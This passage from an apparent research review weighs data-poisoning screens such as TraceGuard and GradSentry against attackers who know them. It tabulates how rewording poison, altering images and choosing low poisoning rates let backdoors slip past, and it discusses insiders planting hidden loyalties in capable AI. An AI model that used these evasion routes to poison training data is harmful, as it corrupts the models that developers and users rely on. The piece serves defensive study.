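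The method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so the defender still has to interpret it. It cannot work on a single dataset of unknown origin. It would suit a company that has bought several datasets from one supplier and can do a small fine-tuning run on each before training its main model. Egan and colleagues have not tested it on traits that appear only under certain conditions. The last step might miss a backdoor, because the amplified model might not show the trait unless its prompt contained the trigger.

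## Attackers who know about the screening

Researchers usually test a screen on attacks designed without it in mind. For example, TraceGuard's average recall of 98.4% comes from a test on 19 attacks that Li and colleagues reproduced from earlier papers. A real attacker may have read about the screen and changed the poison to get past it.

Detectors have a poor record against attackers who know about them. Tan and Shokri (2020) made poisoned examples look like clean ones inside a network while the backdoor still worked. Koh and colleagues (2022) beat poisoning defences on simple classification tasks. Qi and colleagues (2023) questioned the assumption that poisoned and clean examples always form separate groups in a network's features. In *Phantom Transfer*, one kind of poison survived all eleven data-level defences, even though some of the defences used a full description of the attack.

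### Four kinds of attacker

| Attacker | What the attacker knows or can do |
|---|---|
| Unaware | Does not expect any screening |
| Wary | Expects some kind of screen but does not know which |
| Informed | Knows the method and can download the same public model |
| Iterating | Can also test poison against the screen again and again |

Informed and iterating attackers are both adaptive, because they change the poison to suit a particular defence. A wary attacker can take only general precautions, such as keeping captions plausible, but these may be enough. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), an attacker who did not know which defence was in use still got past existing defences for regression models, which predict numbers instead of categories.

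*Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020), a paper on inputs designed to fool a trained model, uses a similar scale. It notes that a defence that is secure against the best-informed attacker is also secure against all the others. This is true because an informed attacker can always ignore what they know. But researchers can test only the attacks they think of, and a badly designed informed attack may do worse than an ordinary one. Passing one adaptive test therefore doesn't show that a screen is secure against every less-informed attacker.

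### What a public model leaves secret

Anyone can download a public screening model and compute the same features as the defender. The defender can keep secret only which model they chose and how they use it, including what they measure and where they set the cut-off. If they use a published method with its default settings, they can keep only the choice of model secret.

The choice of encoder is a weak secret. Cryptographers assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except its key, and they make sure there are too many possible keys to try. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, but a defender might have only a hundred suitable public encoders to choose from. TraceGuard's largest test dataset takes three to four hours per encoder, so an attacker with the same hardware could try all hundred in about two weeks. Most defenders would probably use the encoder that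 the paper recommends.

TraceGuard scores each example by comparing it with the rest of the dataset, which an attacker rarely has in full. This gives the defender a little more protection. But Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows where the data comes from, and someone who poisons web data can download much of the same data. A rough copy may be good enough for practicing the attack, although TraceGuard's results can change a lot when the mixture of data changes.

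If the screen uses a public model, an attacker who knows about it can usually test as many versions of the poisoned data as they like on a private copy, without the defender seeing the failures. If each version had only a 2% chance of passing, and the chances were independent, an attacker who tried 100 versions would have an 87% chance of at least one passing. An attacker who had to submit data to the real screen would be easier to notice. For example, a company might become suspicious of a contractor after rejecting the first few deliveries.

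Other screens let the defender keep more secret. SAGE compares pictures with a few that an expert has verified, using an encoder that Han and colleagues trained themselves in about half an hour. They suggest that this complicates an adaptive attack, since the attacker would have to disguise the poison without the defender's encoder or the list of verified pictures, but they did not test such an attacker. An attacker could use the public training recipe to make a similar encoder, and the verified poisoned pictures come from the attacker's own poison.

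### TraceGuard against a fully informed attacker

Li and colleagues used full knowledge of TraceGuard to alter three of their 19 attacks. They made seven new versions of each by changing the images, the wording or both, and kept the amount of poison the same. To change the images, they used the same CLIP encoder as the screen. They trained models on each version with and without screening, three times each. The table gives the averages for the original attacks and for three altered versions of each.

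| Attack | What changed | Recall | Success without screening | Success after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | Nothing | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | Wording | 100% | 87.3% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | Images | 99.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| BadCLIP++ | Both | 1.0% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav | Nothing | 100% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Wording | 100% | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Images | 75.0% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
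| MP-Nav | Both | 80.0% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Nothing | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Wording | 12.7% | 33.9% | 16.5% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Images | 16.9% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Both | 29.3% | 17.3% | 30.3% |

#### When hiding the poison ruined it

On BadCLIP++, changing both the images and the wording cut TraceGuard's recall to 1.0%. It also cut the attack's success without screening from 87.4% to 8.1%, as expected if evading a screen weakens an attack. The poison that got past the screen had apparently stopped working, and even the remaining 8.1% may be unrelated to it. When only the wording changed, TraceGuard removed every poisoned example, yet models trained on the remaining data still gave the attacker's answer 9.0% of the time.

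But the other versions make it doubtful that evasion itself weakened the attack, because their image changes did so without hiding the poison. Changing only the images reduced the attack's success to 8.8%, although TraceGuard still caught 99.7% of the poison. In another version, which changed both images and wording, TraceGuard again caught 99.7%, and the attack succeeded only 3.3% of the time.

The result therefore fits the premise but doesn't give it much support. A more careful attacker might find changes that hide the poison and weaken it less. Li and colleagues say the loss of strength is consistent with a tradeoff between concealment and strength, but doesn't prove that every successful evasion must weaken the poison.

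The results for MP-Nav were similar. Changing the wording affected neither the attack nor the screen. Changing the images lowered the screen's recall to between 75% and 80%, but the attack then succeeded less than 4% of the time. An attacker would have had a better chance with the original poison, if the data was not screened.

#### When hiding the poison cost little

Text-Guided Backdoor is the best counterexample to the strict form of the premise. With new wording, the screening's recall fell from 100% to 12.7%, and the attack's success rate after screening rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Without screening, the reworded attack succeeded 33.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the original, so it did not become weaker on average. But the three runs varied widely (standard deviation 19 percentage points), so the new wording may still have weakened the attack somewhat.

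The other six altered versions were weaker than the original when nobody screened the data, with average success rates between 11.5% and 19.1%. This agrees with the milder form of the premise, that hiding poison usually weakens it. But it didn't weaken the poison enough to protect the defender. An attacker who expects TraceGuard cares about the success rate after screening, which was between 11.9% and 30.3% for all seven altered versions, compared with 1.6% for the original.

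For four of the seven, average success was higher with screening than without it. The runs vary too much to show that screening helped the attacker, but it clearly did little to hinder the attacker.

TraceGuard probably caught this attack through an unusual shared phrase that the attack didn't need. Its rankings alone found 25.6% of the original poison, and a later step that groups examples sharing such a phrase raised recall to 100%. In the altered versions, recall fell to between 12.7% and 29.3%. For BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, the decisive step was to look for a sharp gap in the feature values, which would explain why new wording made no difference.

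The earlier comparison with estimated training influence shows the same contrast. TraceGuard's best measurement correlated with influence at 0.67 for BadCLIP++, but only 0.26 for Text-Guided Backdoor. Two attacks are far too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the premise can hold for some of a screen's measurements and fail for others.

One reason for caution is the amount of poison Text-Guided Backdoor used. Judging from the removal figures, it made up about 5% of the dataset, compared with roughly 0.3% for BadCLIP++ and 0.6% for MP-Nav. An attacker could hardly poison 5% of a dataset scraped from the open web, but a contractor who supplies a small fine-tuning dataset could.

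#### How hard did the attacker try?

Li and colleagues gave their attacker complete knowledge and the right encoder, which makes this a much harder test than most screens have faced. But they prepared a fixed set of versions and don't report revising any of them after seeing what TraceGuard removed, so the tests provide little evidence about an attacker who makes such revisions.

After screening, an attacker who tried all seven versions and kept the best would have succeeded 10.7% of the time with BadCLIP++, 1.0% with MP-Nav and 30.3% with Text-Guided Backdoor. Seven attempts is a very short search, and a longer one could only raise these figures. Li and colleagues also did not alter the other 16 attacks, so nobody knows whether Text-Guided Backdoor is an exception.

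### Choosing how much poison to plant

An attacker can also change the amount of poison, which requires no knowledge of the screen. TraceGuard found no BadCLIP++ poison at any of the four nonzero rates tested below 5%. Everything it removed at those rates was clean, which increases the poisoned share of the remaining data. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, removing a tenth of the data, all of it clean, raises that share to 1.1%.

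That failure is hard to reconcile with the other BadCLIP++ results. In the adaptive tests, TraceGuard caught all of the original poison at a poisoning rate of about 0.3%. Li and colleagues drew a new sample of clean and poisoned examples for each rate, so which examples the dataset contains may matter more than the amount of poison. TraceGuard also missed nearly all of the BadCLIP++ poison when the dataset also contained poison from three other attacks. Neither failure involved poison that had been altered to get past the screen.

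More poison did not always make detection easier:

- With 20% BadCLIP++ poison, TraceGuard removed almost exactly the right amount of data and caught all the poison. The attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to 4.0%.
- With Concept-Guided Backdoor, recall was 100% at 10% poison but only 3.4% at 20%, where the attack still succeeded 90.4% of the time after screening.
- With 25% TokenSwap poison, TraceGuard caught everything but also discarded a third of the clean data.

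A BadCLIP++ attacker could probably keep the poisoning rate below 5% with little loss, since 0.3% was enough for a success rate of 87.4%. Defenders can't rely on evasion to weaken the attack here, because the attacker gives up only poison they didn't need. An unaware attacker could hit one of these blind spots by luck, and an iterating attacker could check for them before planting any poison.

### GradSentry's adaptive tests

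GradSentry, which scores text by the shape of each example's gradient, did much better in its adaptive tests. Zhao and colleagues ran these tests because they were making the method public. Their simulated attacker knew which score GradSentry uses, how it sets its cut-off and which layer of the model it examines. The attacker disguised the poison to two different degrees in each of four question-answering datasets. GradSentry found all the poison in all eight variants, which cut the attacks' success rate from between 65.9% and almost 100% to zero.

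Zhao and colleagues designed the attack themselves, and people who test their own defence may overlook the same weaknesses they missed when they built it. An attack by an independent team with a reason to break the screen would be a better test.

The attacker was also limited to changing the text around the backdoor, while the trigger and the malicious output had to stay the same. That output was the same added clause as in the main tests, so if GradSentry works partly by detecting longer answers, the clause could have made the poison detectable in every variant.

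Finally, Zhao and colleagues expected their disguise to lower the scores indirectly, but they did not repeatedly revise the poison to find versions that scored low. The balance of correct and mistaken removals was almost the same as for ordinary attacks, so the disguise apparently had little effect on the scores.

The disguised poison remained powerful, but GradSentry could still detect it, so the tests don't show whether hiding poison weakens an attack. Testing this requires poison that is at least partly hidden from GradSentry.

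At one point, Zhao and colleagues conclude that any change that keeps the backdoor effective also keeps its trace in the gradient. Testing eight variants of a single attack cannot establish such a general claim. They later restrict the claim to the attacks they tested and leave attacks designed directly against the score to future research. They expect such an attack to be difficult, partly because text can't be changed in tiny steps as pixels can. Weakening the gradient wouldn't help the attacker, because the score ignores its size. These are sensible reasons to expect evasion to take effort, but nobody has measured how much.

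Little about GradSentry is secret, so an attacker who knew which public model the defender used could compute the score of every poisoned example in advance.

### Would it help to hide the choice of model?

Keeping the choice of public model secret would help if other models can still detect poison that evades one of them. A direct test would keep the attack, the data and the screen the same and change only what the attacker knows about the screening model. No study seems to have done this with a public screening model.

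*ASSET* (2023), which presents a detector for backdoor poison, has the nearest comparison. Its adaptive attackers include one who knows the architecture of the detector's networks and another who has to prepare the poison on a different architecture. But ASSET trains its networks on the suspect data, so the comparison is about knowledge of an architecture, not of a trained model that anyone can download.

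Li and colleagues' tests with other encoders provide indirect evidence that poison altered to evade detection by one model may well be detected by another. Even two encoders from OpenAI gave almost opposite results on unaltered BadCLIP++ poison.

Because of the same differences, choosing an encoder secretly would weaken the screening against ordinary attacks. If a defender picked one of the five tested encoders at random, average recall against the 19 ordinary attacks would be 65.9%, compared with 98.4% for the default encoder. Choosing settings separately for each encoder might reduce this loss. The gain against attackers who know a lot about the screening is unknown.

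Choosing one encoder at random has one advantage over running several together, which is that the defender loses only the clean data that a single encoder flags by mistake. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder the defender picked still has to hide the poison from all of them, and this may weaken the attack more than hiding it from one.

Researchers could measure the benefit without training any models. Li and colleagues have already altered three attacks to evade one encoder, producing 21 versions, and they could screen the same data with the other four encoders. Judging by their published timings, the 84 runs would take a few days at most.

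Timing may protect the defender better than secrecy. Once the defender has stored all the data, the attacker can no longer change it, and the defender can then choose a screening model, perhaps one that did not exist when the attacker made the poison. An attacker can still prepare for the models they expect, but they cannot test poison against a future one. This works less well for a company that buys data continuously from the same suppliers, because a supplier can learn from what the company accepts.

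### Secrecy and open testing

Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers attackers, such as a foreign government or an employee of the AI company, who try to give a very capable AI system a hidden loyalty to a person or group. Forethought suggests that the company could restrict information about its filter to a few people if such an attacker could practise against the filter until the poison went undetected.

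Forethought makes this conditional suggestion in what it calls a rough note, as part of a programme of testing. One team would set up its best filters and audits and then stop changing them. An opposing team would try to get poison through with growing advantages, such as permission to insert large amounts of data, to practise against the fixed defences and to inspect the model partway through training. If the attackers succeeded, the defenders would first try to improve their methods. They would add protections such as secrecy only if that failed, and they would have to show that these were necessary and made a difference.

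Secrecy is most justified against insiders. An employee who knows the exact model, settings and cut-off can privately test poison against the screening. A company can easily withhold these details from most of its staff, who would then have to guess them. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that studying the patterns that expose poison could also help attackers.

But secrecy also hides a screen's faults from people who could fix them. Li and colleagues looked for TraceGuard's faults and published them, so buyers know that it fails at low poison rates, depends on one encoder and is weak against new wording. A company with a secret screen of the same quality might know only its average recall, and would probably trust it too much. It might also keep trusting the screen after the details leaked, since an attacker who had seen them would have no reason to say so.

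A company can publish the method and let outsiders attack it with full information, while keeping private which model it will use on a particular dataset and where it will set the cut-off. Keeping these details private adds some protection and has almost no downside if the screen also works against attackers who know them. A screen that works only when attackers lack these details will probably fail eventually, because a determined attacker can try every plausible combination of model and cut-off.
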